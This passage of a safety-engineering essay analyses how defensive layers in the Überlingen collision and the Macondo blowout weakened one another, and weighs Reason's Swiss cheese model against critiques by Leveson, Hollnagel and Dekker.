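The controller had little chance of knowing what the maintenance work had disabled. Neither controller had read the written notices about it, but the BFU thought this made little difference, because the notices did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. One memo mentioned the fallback mode without saying that the visual alert would disappear. The system manager briefed the controllers in person but left out the details of the computer disconnection. He and a coordinator from management stayed on that night, but nobody had told the controller what either of them was there to do, and he assumed that the system manager had gone home.

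The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11, flying at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same height 21 seconds earlier, with the controller's permission. The aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart and converging at right angles, but the controller did not notice. The paper strips summarizing each flight were not enough to show the conflict, because they listed no point where the two routes crossed.

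### The last two minutes

The BFU's reconstruction gives the following sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighboring control center in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which the Zurich controller could order a normal descent and keep the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
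| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | The Zurich computer issues an audible conflict alert, but nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

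The missing visual alert probably mattered a great deal. It was set to appear two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. At the speed these two were closing, it would have appeared at about 21:33, some 50 seconds before the last moment for a normal descent. The computer issued the audible alert only when the aircraft were already within that distance. Later checks found nothing wrong with the audible alert.

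The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, getting first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU concluded that they had done all they could. It thought a broadcast would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

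The pilots could not have solved the problem by sight either. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but at night and at that height nobody could judge the Boeing's altitude or path well enough to choose a safe maneuver.

The remaining safeguard was TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. If a collision threatens, the TCAS units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend. According to simulations by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organization, the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

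The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory. The instructor commanding the Tupolev told the pilot at the controls to descend while the controller was still speaking. The pilot pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS advised a climb. A copilot in a spare seat, with no official duties on the flight, pointed out the conflict between the two instructions. The instructor answered that the controller was "guiding us down."

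Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later the controller repeated his instruction because nobody on the Tupolev had acknowledged it. He also told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left. The instructor acknowledged the instruction, the pilot pushed the column forward again, and the aircraft descended faster. The controller saw that the Tupolev was going down, thought he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus.

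### Which failures were behavioral coupling

Several layers failed that night from a shared cause, the maintenance work. It removed both the visual alert and the direct telephone lines. It also weakened the controller as a layer, because the failed calls to Friedrichshafen took up his attention. None of this required anyone to relax or trust another safeguard.

Karlsruhe could help only by reaching Zurich, so in practice it depended on the same telephone lines. A drawing of the defenses would still show it as a separate slice, because it had its own staff and its own working alert. The defect in the backup telephones resembles the hidden faults that Rasmussen described, since it caused harm once the main lines were off.

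The Tupolev crew's response to TCAS is the clearest case of behavioral coupling. Their system worked and at least one of them understood its advisory to climb, but they descended because the controller, another safety layer, had told them to. The control column movements support this reading. The pilot began to ease the descent after the advisory, then steepened it again two seconds after the controller started repeating his instruction.

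This coupling differs from that of the tank operator, who relied on a cut-off and stopped paying attention. The Tupolev's crew were paying close attention and had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and a half before the first instruction. They had difficulty because two layers gave them opposite solutions to the same problem, and they had to choose one within seconds.

The controller's late intervention may have been worse than none. If he had not noticed the conflict, the crew would have had only the TCAS advisory to act on, and Eurocontrol's simulations indicate that following it would have kept the aircraft apart. The Swiss cheese drawing has no obvious way to show a layer that lets a hazard through and then interferes with the next layer.

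Suppose, as an invented example, that crews fail to follow TCAS in 2% of alerts when nobody else is giving them instructions, and in 40% when a controller has just told them to do the opposite. If one in five of the conflicts that reach TCAS comes with an opposing instruction, crews will fail to follow it in 9.6% of alerts overall, nearly five times the rate measured in a test without a controller. The conflicts that reach TCAS are the ones a controller has missed or noticed late, so late instructions are likely to be more common in them than in air traffic generally.

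The crew's choice also had causes outside the cockpit. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the required response differently because the ICAO rules were ambiguous. The Tupolev's crew had TCAS training, but none of them had practiced complete flights as a team in a simulator, which the Boeing's pilots did regularly. With a single, well-rehearsed rule, the crew might have known which instruction to follow before the two layers gave conflicting ones. The BFU thought the only sensible rule was that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory at once and then tell the controller.

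Such a rule deliberately creates a dependence between the layers, because the controller must give up authority over the aircraft's height when TCAS intervenes. The controller also has to know about the advisory, and may otherwise keep giving instructions based on outdated information. The Zurich radar display refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew had reported the descent by radio, but not until 23 seconds after the advisory, when the controller was busy with the Airbus.

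The second controller's absence was also a form of coupling, though a much simpler one. A controller could go and rest only because a colleague stayed behind. Two controllers were on the duty roster, but in practice one did the work of both. The BFU noted that the arrangement made night shifts more comfortable and removed any chance of a colleague noticing a mistake. It treated management's tolerance of the practice as a separate cause of the accident. According to FlightGlobal, Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

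### The conflict alert as a working aid

A slower kind of coupling may also have played a part. Reason discussed the collision at a workshop in 2004, and an annex to a later Eurocontrol report covers the discussion there. The annex suggests that controllers had come to use the conflict alert as a working aid, and that this may have eroded their skill at predicting conflicts.

If so, the alert had become the primary check instead of a backup. Its designers would have expected the controller to look for conflicts first and the software to detect any the controller missed. A controller who waits for the alert removes the first of these checks. As with Rasmussen's hidden faults, nobody would notice the loss until the alert was missing, as it was on July 1.

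Telling the controllers about the outage might have made them look more carefully, and a manager who understood its effects could have put more people on duty. People who have been taking less care can start taking more at once, but if the controllers had lost some of their skill, they would have needed practice to rebuild it.

The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the evidence from the Tupolev's cockpit. The BFU explained the controller's oversight by his workload, the thin staffing and his decision to concentrate on the Airbus. Those are enough to account for it even if his skill at prediction was perfect. He also had about eight years of experience as a controller. Researchers can't tell from a single accident whether a controller had lost skill or just performed badly that night. To test the annex's suggestion, they would have to compare how well controllers predict conflicts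 after long periods with and without the alert.

The difference between the two explanations matters for prevention. A second controller at the next workstation would have reduced the workload and might have spotted the conflict on the radar. But if both controllers had learned to wait for the alert, the second would have added less protection than expected from doubling the staff, because the missing alert would have affected them both.

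### Past its sell-by date?

At the 2004 workshop, Reason asked whether the Swiss cheese model was out of date. That December, *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) also re-examined the accident, with a more detailed timeline from the points of view of both crews and the controller.

Reason had already expressed a different doubt in his 1997 book, where he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward looking for causes remote in time and place from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze call this perhaps the first critique of the model. They also quote a 2004 paper by Young and colleagues, who complained that rigid use of the model could turn an investigation into "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor. Both criticisms concern how far back investigators should look and do not address whether a weakness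 in one layer can change the next.

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, published in the year of the collision, safety researcher Sidney Dekker objected that layers of defense are not independent and can "interact, support or erode one another."

Überlingen has examples of all three. The controller's instruction interacted with the TCAS advisory. If the workshop annex is right, the conflict alert eroded the skill it was supposed to back up. The controllers in Karlsruhe tried to support their colleague in Zurich, much as the controllers in Reason's 1990 paper gathered around someone with too many aircraft on the screen. Dekker's point therefore applies to helpful dependence too. A designer who removed every connection between layers would also have removed the telephone line that Karlsruhe needed.

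The objection also goes further than Reason's own remark that holes move, since holes can move without affecting one another. Dekker claims that what happens in one layer can change another.

### What the 2006 report conceded

Eurocontrol published *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* in 2006. Reason wrote it with Erik Hollnagel, who had classed the model as "complex linear" two years earlier, and Jean Paries, an aviation safety specialist. They quote Dekker's objection and accept much of it. They concede that the model does not explain how the parts of a system interact and that it is weak at predicting accidents.

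Both concessions fit Überlingen. After the collision, an investigator could easily draw a slice for each safeguard and label the holes. But in June 2002 the same drawing would not have shown a safety manager that one maintenance job could disable two safeguards, or that a late instruction from the ground could turn a crew against TCAS. Other methods could have revealed both problems in advance. The company could have listed what the maintenance would do to each workstation, but the BFU found no such list in its instructions. Someone could also have compared the rules for controllers, crews and TCAS to see what would happen when they disagreed.

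Reason had once drawn a diagram that allowed for more interaction, which Larouzee and Le Coze found in a 1995 aviation book he wrote with Maurino and colleagues. It runs from top to bottom, uses double-headed arrows for feedback, and presents an accident as a loss of control arising from interactions among the organization, the workplace, the defenses and people's risky acts. Reason quickly abandoned this diagram, and the simpler drawing with no feedback became famous. Larouzee and Le Coze knew of no later work that used the 1995 version.

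The 2006 report defends the model as a means of communication, not a detailed theory. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, it admits that no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject the model, and compares it in this respect to Freud's. The model was not intended to be scientific in that sense. This is a reasonable defense of a teaching aid, but if no possible result could count against the model, an accident like Überlingen cannot count in its favor either. And because the model does not describe how the layers interact, it gives no reason to assume that they are independent.

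The claim that the model communicates well has some support, but people can recognize a picture without agreeing on what it means. In Safeguard's *pure reason*, Dekker recalled that Reason once told him the slices had "instant brand recognition, like the McDonald's arches." Yet in Perneger's study, only about half of the health professionals correctly read the arrow as a path leading to an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. These are basic parts of the drawing, and readers would be even less likely to infer that one slice might alter another, since the drawing has no symbol for it.

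The report has three authors, so it doesn't show how much of this Reason himself conceded. Hollnagel had already published his own criticisms, and some of the concessions may reflect his views more than Reason's. Larouzee and Le Coze treat the passage about the missing crucial experiment as Reason's own view, but all three authors signed the report. Reason's later books are a better guide to what he thought.

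### Reason's verdicts in 2008 and 2016

Reason kept the model. In *The Human Contribution* (2008) he wrote, "I still think of it as a systemic model," and said it was mainly about how unsafe acts and latent conditions combine to breach defenses. He thought that there was no single right view of accidents, and that in his field the truth was mostly unknowable and mattered less than "practical utility."

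Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's use of the word "systemic" on the grounds that his model includes senior decision makers as well as front-line workers. Überlingen suits a systemic model in that sense, because managers tolerated the single-controller night shift and failed to explain the effects of the maintenance. But a model can trace every hole back to management and still leave out how the holes affect one another. The controller gave the instruction that overrode TCAS, and its effect depended on what the crew believed about his authority.

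Practical utility is a fair standard, and the model only partly meets it. For an investigator, it is a useful reminder to keep looking after finding the first mistake. Without it, one might have blamed the controller for Überlingen and stopped there. A manager deciding whether to add a safeguard needs an estimate of how the people already in the system will respond to it, which the model does not provide. Regulators faced that question when they required TCAS in large aircraft over Europe, with a final deadline of September 2001, nine months before the collision. The equipment was in both cockpits by July 2002, but the rules for using it alongside air traffic control were still inconsistent.

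In this period Reason also warned against expecting too much from system changes alone. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported his view that people on the front line have few opportunities to change the system quickly, and that they may learn helplessness if an approach virtually ignores their contribution. He wanted to combine system improvements with mental skills that help individuals avoid errors. His warning has some bearing on coupling, since a worker who thinks that only the organization can prevent accidents may take less care, just as someone who trusts another safeguard may. Yet individual skill would not have been enough in the Tupolev. The copilot noticed the contradiction and said so twice, but the crew also needed to know which instruction took priority.

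Reason returned to the subject in *Organizational Accidents Revisited* (2016), which extends the ideas of his 1997 book by applying a standardized causal analysis to about ten organizational accidents. Using the same analysis for each accident makes it easier to find causes that recur. But his main evidence was still accidents, and a set of accidents, like the disasters Rasmussen cited, cannot show how often one layer weakens another.

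## The Macondo blowout of 2010 and barriers that relied on one another

On the evening of April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, the floating rig that had drilled it. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton supplied and pumped the cement.

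The people running the safety layers at Macondo mostly agreed with one another but were wrong, whereas at Überlingen two layers gave a crew opposite instructions. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2022), in *Decisões desastrosas*, the Portuguese edition of his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*, argued that the barriers at Macondo failed together because people at each one counted on the others. If the barriers had been independent, he wrote, the chance of all of them failing at once would have been infinitesimal. He compared them to falling dominoes, because the other barriers failed once BP's engineers had wrongly declared the cement a success.

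His account combines documents, sworn testimony and his own judgments about what people were thinking. Much of the evidence comes from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, whose investigators sometimes reached more cautious conclusions than he did.

### What stood between the oil and the rig

The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave, and another rig would come later to start production. The weight of a heavy drilling fluid called mud had so far held down the oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so something else had to keep the well closed.

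The main barrier was a cement seal at the bottom of the well, about 13,000 feet below the seabed. Contractors could evaluate the cement by lowering an instrument into the well. The crew could also test the seal by reducing the pressure in the well and checking whether anything flowed in. While replacing the mud, the crew were supposed to compare how much fluid went into the well with how much came out, because a surplus would mean that oil or gas was entering. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a five-story stack of valves on the seabed. It could close the well, and in an emergency its shears were meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

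Hopkins did not count the evaluation as a separate barrier, because BP planned to use it only if something else suggested a problem with the cement.

### A risky cement job with checks to follow

BP's engineers chose a well design that was cheaper and would make production easier but made cementing harder. They had to use little cement, pump it slowly and mix it with nitrogen to make a light foam that could be unstable. They knew these choices made failure more likely. According to Hopkins, they saw this as a purely commercial risk, since BP would discover any failure and pay to repair it, but discovering a failure depended on the later checks.

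One piece of evidence is an e-mail in which an engineer shrugged off a decision about the cement and predicted that things would probably be fine. Hopkins thought the engineer was implicitly relying on later tests, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention any. The stronger evidence involves a valve in the well that should have activated at 500 to 700 pounds per square inch (psi). The crew had to raise the pressure to 3,142 psi before anything happened, and the mud then circulated at a lower pressure than expected. The engineers could not explain this, but they later said they had felt comfortable going ahead because they knew that someone would test the cement.

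This is behavioral coupling, much like the tank operator's reliance on his cut-off: people accepted a weaker barrier because another would follow.

Hopkins also cites hearing testimony about two men on the rig who were uneasy about the foamed cement. Transocean's senior manager remarked that the preventer's shears were there for such situations. BP's representative reportedly warned the crew to be careful with the nitrogen and ready to close the preventer. Hopkins took both remarks as signs of misplaced faith in the last barrier. But engineers on shore had made the decisions about the cement, and someone who warns a crew to be ready is asking them to be more vigilant.

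Some specialists thought the engineers could reasonably expect later checks to catch a bad cement job. Hopkins disagreed, citing a regulator's study that found cementing problems were among the most significant factors in Gulf blowouts from 1992 to 2006. Later checks had not prevented those blowouts. The engineers never told the people running the pressure test how much depended on it.

### The evaluation that BP canceled

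When the pumping ended, early on April 20, as much fluid seemed to have come back up as had gone down. The engineers took this as proof that the cement had reached the right place and declared the job a success. Hopkins lists four ways the cement could have failed: it leaked into the surrounding rock, the foam broke down, channels of mud remained in it, or mud contaminated it. The returning fluid was evidence only against a leak into the rock.

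BP had flown in a team from the contractor Schlumberger in case the cement needed evaluating. During a 7:30 a.m. call, BP decided to send the team home, and the team left by helicopter at about 11:15. The evaluation would have cost about $128,000, plus rig time at roughly $1 million a day. The National Commission estimated that canceling it saved about eight hours, while Hopkins estimated 12 to 18.

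Graham Dalzell, in *Commentary on the book by Andrew Hopkins*, lists BP's decision to cancel the evaluation after the pressure test. According to the commission's timeline, the contractors left hours before the test began, so a successful test cannot have been BP's reason for canceling. The engineers may still have felt safer canceling because the test was to come.

There is good evidence that people believed the cement was sound. BP's wells team leader said that everyone involved on the rig had been "completely satisfied with the job." But BP was also following a decision tree that an engineer had drawn on April 15, which called for evaluating the cement only if fluid went missing during pumping. The main mistake was therefore in a rule written before anyone had pumped the cement. The commission also noted that operators would not normally evaluate cement at this stage.

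It is uncertain whether an evaluation would have prevented the accident. Hopkins and Halliburton both thought it would probably have revealed the failure. BP told the National Academy of Engineering, which ran its own investigation, that this was unlikely. Each company had an interest in its answer, and the commission could not determine exactly how the cement had failed.

### The test result that the crew explained away

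The pressure test began that afternoon. The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push mud out of the upper part of the well, then closed a rubber seal in the preventer to hold up the heavy mud above it. If the cement was sound, they should have been able to let the pressure out of the drill pipe, close it and see the gauge stay at zero. The commission reconstructed what happened instead:

| Time | What the crew did | What the gauges showed afterward |
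|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Let pressure out of the drill pipe, but could get it down only to 260 psi | Drill pipe rose to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tightened a leaking seal and reduced the pressure to zero | Drill pipe rose to 773 psi |
| 5:53 p.m. | Reduced the pressure again, this time through a second pipe called the kill line | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi |
| About 7:15 p.m. | Reduced the kill line to zero and watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line stayed at zero, drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

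Both pipes led to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. All the companies later agreed that the 1,400 psi meant the cement had failed. But that night, the group accepted the kill line's reading and attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect," in which the mud above the rubber seal supposedly pressed through it. Every industry expert the commission consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have disappeared once the crew released it.

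Hopkins argued that the group could not accept a failed test because its members "knew" that the cement was good. Similarly, it appeared to the National Commission's investigators that the group had assumed success and kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves.

Both accounts infer what the group was thinking from what it did. The Transocean men who proposed the bladder effect died in the accident. BP's two representatives on the rig declined to speak to the commission, so its investigators had to rely on BP's notes of earlier interviews and on testimony from a BP trainee. The representatives' and trainee's accounts agree, but all three come from BP's side, and Transocean disputed them.

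The mistake probably had other causes besides faith in the cement. Neither BP representative had calculated what pressures to expect, and one still defended the bladder effect a week after the blowout, which suggests that he misunderstood the physics. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean did not train its crews to interpret it. Two BP representatives from other rigs said they had never seen such a test fail, so a crew might have expected a pass even without hearing that the cement was good.

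The reading of zero on the kill line may also have had a physical cause. BP had pumped down an unusually large amount of leftover material, made for plugging cracks in rock, to avoid disposing of it as hazardous waste, and some of it may have clogged the line. If the line had been clear, both gauges would have shown 1,400 psi, and the group might have recognized the failure.

The group took the test seriously. They spent about three hours on it, though it usually takes 45 minutes, and one of BP's representatives questioned the reading for so long that the rig crew found it funny. If the group's belief in the cement affected the test, it probably did so by making them accept a poor explanation, because they were still looking hard for one, unlike the relaxed checkers in the earlier examples. Telling them to be more careful might only have made the discussion longer.

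Hopkins also points out that the engineers' decision tree had no branch for a failed test. The commission found that an engineer left the test out of a draft plan on April 12, and that a colleague had to tell him to include it. Both documents predate the cement job, so its apparent success cannot explain the omissions. The omissions show how little thought the engineers had given to a test they were counting on.

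Responsibility for the test is a clearer example of coupling. The US Chemical Safety Board, in a 2016 report quoted in Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, found that BP and Transocean had each presumed the other was responsible for a proper test procedure. BP's engineering managers said afterward that brief instructions should have been enough because Transocean's crew knew how to run the test. Transocean said its crew were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret such complex results. Both companies had legal reasons to make these claims, but the written instructions support the Board's finding, since one late version told the crew only to conduct the test. Because each company relied on the other, the test would have been weaker whatever anyone thought of the cement.

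### Nobody watching the well

At about 8 p.m. the group declared that the well had passed, and the crew went back to replacing mud with seawater. Oil and gas began to enter the well about an hour later. Transocean's drillers were supposed to notice, and so was a mudlogger, a technician from another company whom BP paid to monitor the well separately. Both needed to compare the volume of fluid going into the well with the volume coming out. But for several hours that afternoon the crew had sent the returning fluid straight to a supply ship without measuring it, and in the evening they sent it into the sea. A mudlogger complained in the afternoon that she could not do her job properly, but nobody acted on her complaint.

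Hopkins thought the drillers saw no need to watch closely because others had twice declared the well safe. A witness at the official inquiry did describe a general feeling at that stage of a job that the work was over. According to the Chief Counsel's report, as quoted by Human Factors 101, the driller and his supervisor "appear to have put any concerns about the test behind them." Both men had died, so this is an inference, like Hopkins's explanation.

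Habit and hurry could explain much of the same behavior. A Transocean employee testified that the rig's crew sometimes pumped fluid directly to a ship, and Hopkins accepted that this may have been normal. Workers were also due at midnight to clean the tanks, which had to be empty by then. The test result cannot explain the transfer to the ship, because the crew made the transfer before the well had passed the test. The result more plausibly explains what they missed later. At one point, according to Dalzell, the drill pipe pressure rose by 246 psi in five and a half minutes with the pumps off, a sign that something was pushing up from below.

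A near miss four months earlier makes this explanation more believable. On another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, oil or gas entered a well after a similar test had succeeded, but the crew closed the well in time. Human Factors 101 quotes an internal Transocean presentation that described the crew's view of the risk as "blinkered" by the test result. Transocean had therefore identified this kind of coupling before Macondo, but the lesson does not appear to have reached the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*.

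### The blowout preventer

The preventer's designers had assumed that a crew would notice a problem early. By the time the crew on the *Deepwater Horizon* activated the preventer, oil and gas had passed it and were rushing toward the rig. The drill pipe had also bent inside the preventer, and the shears could not cut through it. Hopkins therefore thought the preventer failed largely because the monitoring had failed.

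This dependence is physical, since the preventer would have faced the same flow whatever had caused the delay. But if the crew stopped watching because they trusted the test, their trust also made the preventer less likely to work. Hopkins noticed the paradox that the shears are needed only when a crew is not watching the well closely enough to close it early, which is also when they are least likely to work.

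The preventer also had limitations unrelated to the crew's beliefs. Its shears could not cut the thick joints that made up about a tenth of the drill pipe. Dalzell adds that one of its two control units had flat batteries and the other had a defective valve. Hopkins reports that federal investigators concluded poor maintenance was not why the preventer failed to seal the well. They thought the pipe had probably bent at about the moment the crew lost control of the well, so reacting a little faster after that might not have helped.

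In 2009 Transocean commissioned a study of how such preventers performed in real emergencies. It found 11 cases in which deepwater crews lost control of a well and activated the preventer, which worked in only six. The 45% failure rate is a conditional miss rate, because it covers only emergencies that the earlier barriers had failed to stop. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. Even 17% is high for a device that people were treating as their last resort.

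### Reliance built into BP's risk assessments

BP's own paperwork contains evidence of reliance that does not depend on guessing what anyone was thinking. In 2009 the company assessed the general risk of losing control of a well in the Gulf and rated the danger to people as "low," reasoning that a crew would see the warning signs in time to evacuate. This assumed that someone would be monitoring the well. Under BP's rules, a relatively junior manager could approve the precautions for a low risk. Only top executives could have paid for better preventers or safer rigs, so the assumption about monitoring made BP less likely to strengthen the barriers that would be needed if monitoring failed.

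Another BP method for rating risks reserved its lowest likelihood rating for accidents that required several independent failures. Hopkins applied it to a blowout like Macondo. The overall risk was "moderate" when he assumed the failures were independent. It rose to "high," a level he thought almost anyone would find unacceptable, once he allowed them to be connected.

### How well the dominoes fit

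In Hopkins's account of Macondo, the engineers accepted riskier cement because a test would follow, and the people running the test then trusted the cement because the engineers had approved it. The two groups relied on each other, as the two medication checkers did. The comparison with dominoes leaves out half of this account, because dominoes fall in only one direction.

Comparing the barriers to falling dominoes would wrongly suggest that each failure had to cause the next. The people at Macondo had several chances to stop, and BP's representative came close when he kept questioning the 1,400 psi reading. Their beliefs about the cement probably made a mistake more likely, but did not make it inevitable.

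The barriers also shared causes of weakness. The well was more than 38 days behind schedule, and BP had spent over $142 million on it against a planned $96 million. Pressure to finish could have encouraged the cheaper design, the canceled evaluation and the careless monitoring even if nobody had relied on another barrier. The National Commission traced all the technical failures to poor management by the companies, which is a common-cause explanation. That explanation and the one based on reliance between barriers can both be true, but they call for different remedies. Giving the crew more time would have eased the pressure, but an unhurried crew might still have explained away the test result because it trusted the cement.

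One company told Hopkins that it assumes its cement has failed and routinely evaluates it. In one well, the evaluation found that the cement had failed. The company repaired it, got an unclear result from a second evaluation and continued the repair over a partner's objections, and the well took still more cement. Under such a rule, the company does the next check even if an engineer has declared the cement job a success. The commission described a similar fix for the preventer. If the crew had closed it before replacing the mud, it would have been a physical barrier from the start and would not have depended on anyone noticing the flow. Before the accident, the industry considered this unnecessary for most wells.

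BP nominally had several barriers between the oil and the crew. By the evening of April 20, the later barriers were less likely to work because people trusted the cement. Nobody can say how much less likely, because no comparable crew ran the same test after hearing that the cement might be bad.

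## The dispute over whether the model assumes independent barriers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the Swiss cheese model as a row of dominoes and said it treats barriers as independent. Hopkins, who had earlier compared the barriers at Macondo to falling dominoes, defended the model against the domino criticism. If Leveson is right about independence, Reason's model is at fault when people multiply miss rates that they shouldn't; otherwise, those people have added the assumption themselves.

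### Leveson's case against the model

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, explained workplace injuries as a row of five falling dominoes: a worker's ancestry and social environment, the worker's faults, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each knocked over the next, and an employer could stop the sequence by removing the middle one. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, wrote that Reason had "reinvented" this model with cheese in place of dominoes. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, called the two models identical except for their graphics. In both models, she wrote, failures occur in a fixed order and each is "necessary and sufficient" for the next.

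In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010), Leveson wrote of the model that "independence of the barriers is assumed," a(passage) that Larouzee and Le Coze quote. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she cites as evidence a line from Reason's 1990 book, which says that the chance of a hazard finding gaps in all the defenses at once is "very small indeed." She thought he was making the same mistake as risk analysts who multiply small probabilities together.

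Taken literally, Leveson's two charges contradict each other. If barriers fall like dominoes, the second always fails when the first does, but if they are independent, the first one's failure has no effect on whether the second fails. Leveson may have meant the dominoes more loosely, as a complaint that Reason arranged events in a single line and left out feedback. That complaint is compatible with independence, but it is much milder than calling the models identical.

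The line from Reason's book is also weak evidence, because barriers can rarely fail together even if their failures are not independent. Suppose two barriers each miss 1% of hazards overall, but the second misses 20% of those that get past the first. One hazard in 500 then gets through both, which is still rare but 20 times the 1 in 10,000 that independence would give.

Leveson's accident cases are stronger, at least as evidence that assuming independence is dangerous. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas that killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. A gas scrubber, a flare tower, water sprays, a refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation. If five protections were each out of service 10% of the time, independently, all five would be out at once for only about five minutes a year. Leveson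 traced the failures to decisions by a company that was losing money on the plant and had halved its operating and maintenance staff.

Most of this is common-cause failure, but one detail is an example of behavioral coupling. The operating manual required staff to keep the chemical at 5°C or below, and an alarm was supposed to sound at 11°C. Managers turned off the refrigeration to save money, and the chemical usually sat at nearly 20°C. They then raised the alarm's threshold to 20°C. Managers weakened the alarm because they had already removed the refrigeration, whereas people in the earlier examples relaxed because they trusted another layer.

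Leveson's discussion of the *Titanic* is closer to those earlier examples. The ship was going too fast, the crew kept a poor watch for icebergs, and there were too few lifeboats and no lifeboat drills. She argued, but did not demonstrate, that mistaken confidence in an unsinkable ship most likely contributed to all of these. If so, trust in the hull weakened several other protections at once.

### Hollnagel and Dekker

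Hollnagel's criticism was more moderate. Larouzee and Le Coze explain that in 2004 he divided accident models into three classes. In simple linear models, one event leads to the next. In complex linear models, hidden weaknesses combine with risky acts. In systemic models, causes and effects interact and change over time. He put the Swiss cheese model in the complex linear class, and in a passage reproduced in *Safety III* he described its view of accidents as "composite linear causality." Leveson thought Reason's model didn't deserve even this distinction and called it a minor variation on Heinrich's. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, from 2025, still groups the two models together, as she did, and calls them "chain-of-event" models.

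Hollnagel's label, "complex linear model", fits better because an accident in Reason's model needs several things to go wrong, whereas a single push topples a row of dominoes. The model is missing any interaction between weaknesses, which can add up to an accident in a complex linear model but don't change one another.

Dekker's 2006 objection, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, was that safety staff who think of a system as a set of independent parts may work on the quality of each part and fail to consider the whole. A hospital makes this mistake if it tests its checkers only separately.

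In his 2015 book, *Safety Differently*, Dekker argued much more broadly that the Swiss cheese model preserved "centuries-old Cartesian-Newtonian ideas" about cause and effect. He linked Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to a belief that large accidents must have large causes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replied that the law does not imply this. Someone who pulls a trigger applies very little force and can still kill a person. Dekker also argued that Descartes's separation of mind from matter encourages investigators to stop at human error. Hopkins answered that investigators using Reason's model would look for the causes of an error, such as a dial that was hard to read in poor light.

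Hopkins is convincing on both points, but neither concerns independence. Dekker's 2006 warning about treating a system as separate parts does not depend on Newton or Descartes, and Hopkins's replies do not refute it.

### Layers as controllers in Leveson's STAMP

Leveson's own alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as a problem of control. In STAMP, a layer is a controller, meaning a person, device or organization that acts to keep a process within safe limits. Each controller works from a model of the process, which may be a pilot's understanding of what the aircraft is doing or a set of values in software, and it needs feedback to keep that model accurate. When several controllers share a process, their models must agree and their actions must be coordinated. An accident can therefore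 happen even if no component breaks, because one controller's model of what another has done or will do is wrong. Investigators using STAMP identify the limits the controllers should have enforced and then work out why they did not.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes an explosion in an Air Force system that shows why a controller's beliefs matter. The system had a pressure relief valve and a backup valve that the operator was supposed to open if the first one stuck. The operator sent the command to open the first valve, and its indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The lights showed only that power had reached it. The operator thought the valve had opened and did not use the backup, and the system exploded. Analysts had correctly estimated that both valves were unlikely to fail at the same time. But whenever the first valve stuck and the lights came on, the operator was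 likely to leave the backup unused, however reliable it was.

Leveson cited the psychologist Jacques Leplat's view that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or where their areas of responsibility meet. In several of her examples, people at such a point misjudged one another. Before the launch that lost a Milstar satellite, nobody tested the rocket's software with the tape that would be used, because each group involved in testing assumed another was doing it. In 1994, American forces shot down American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The air traffic controller for that area thought a surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there, but the officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft farther south.

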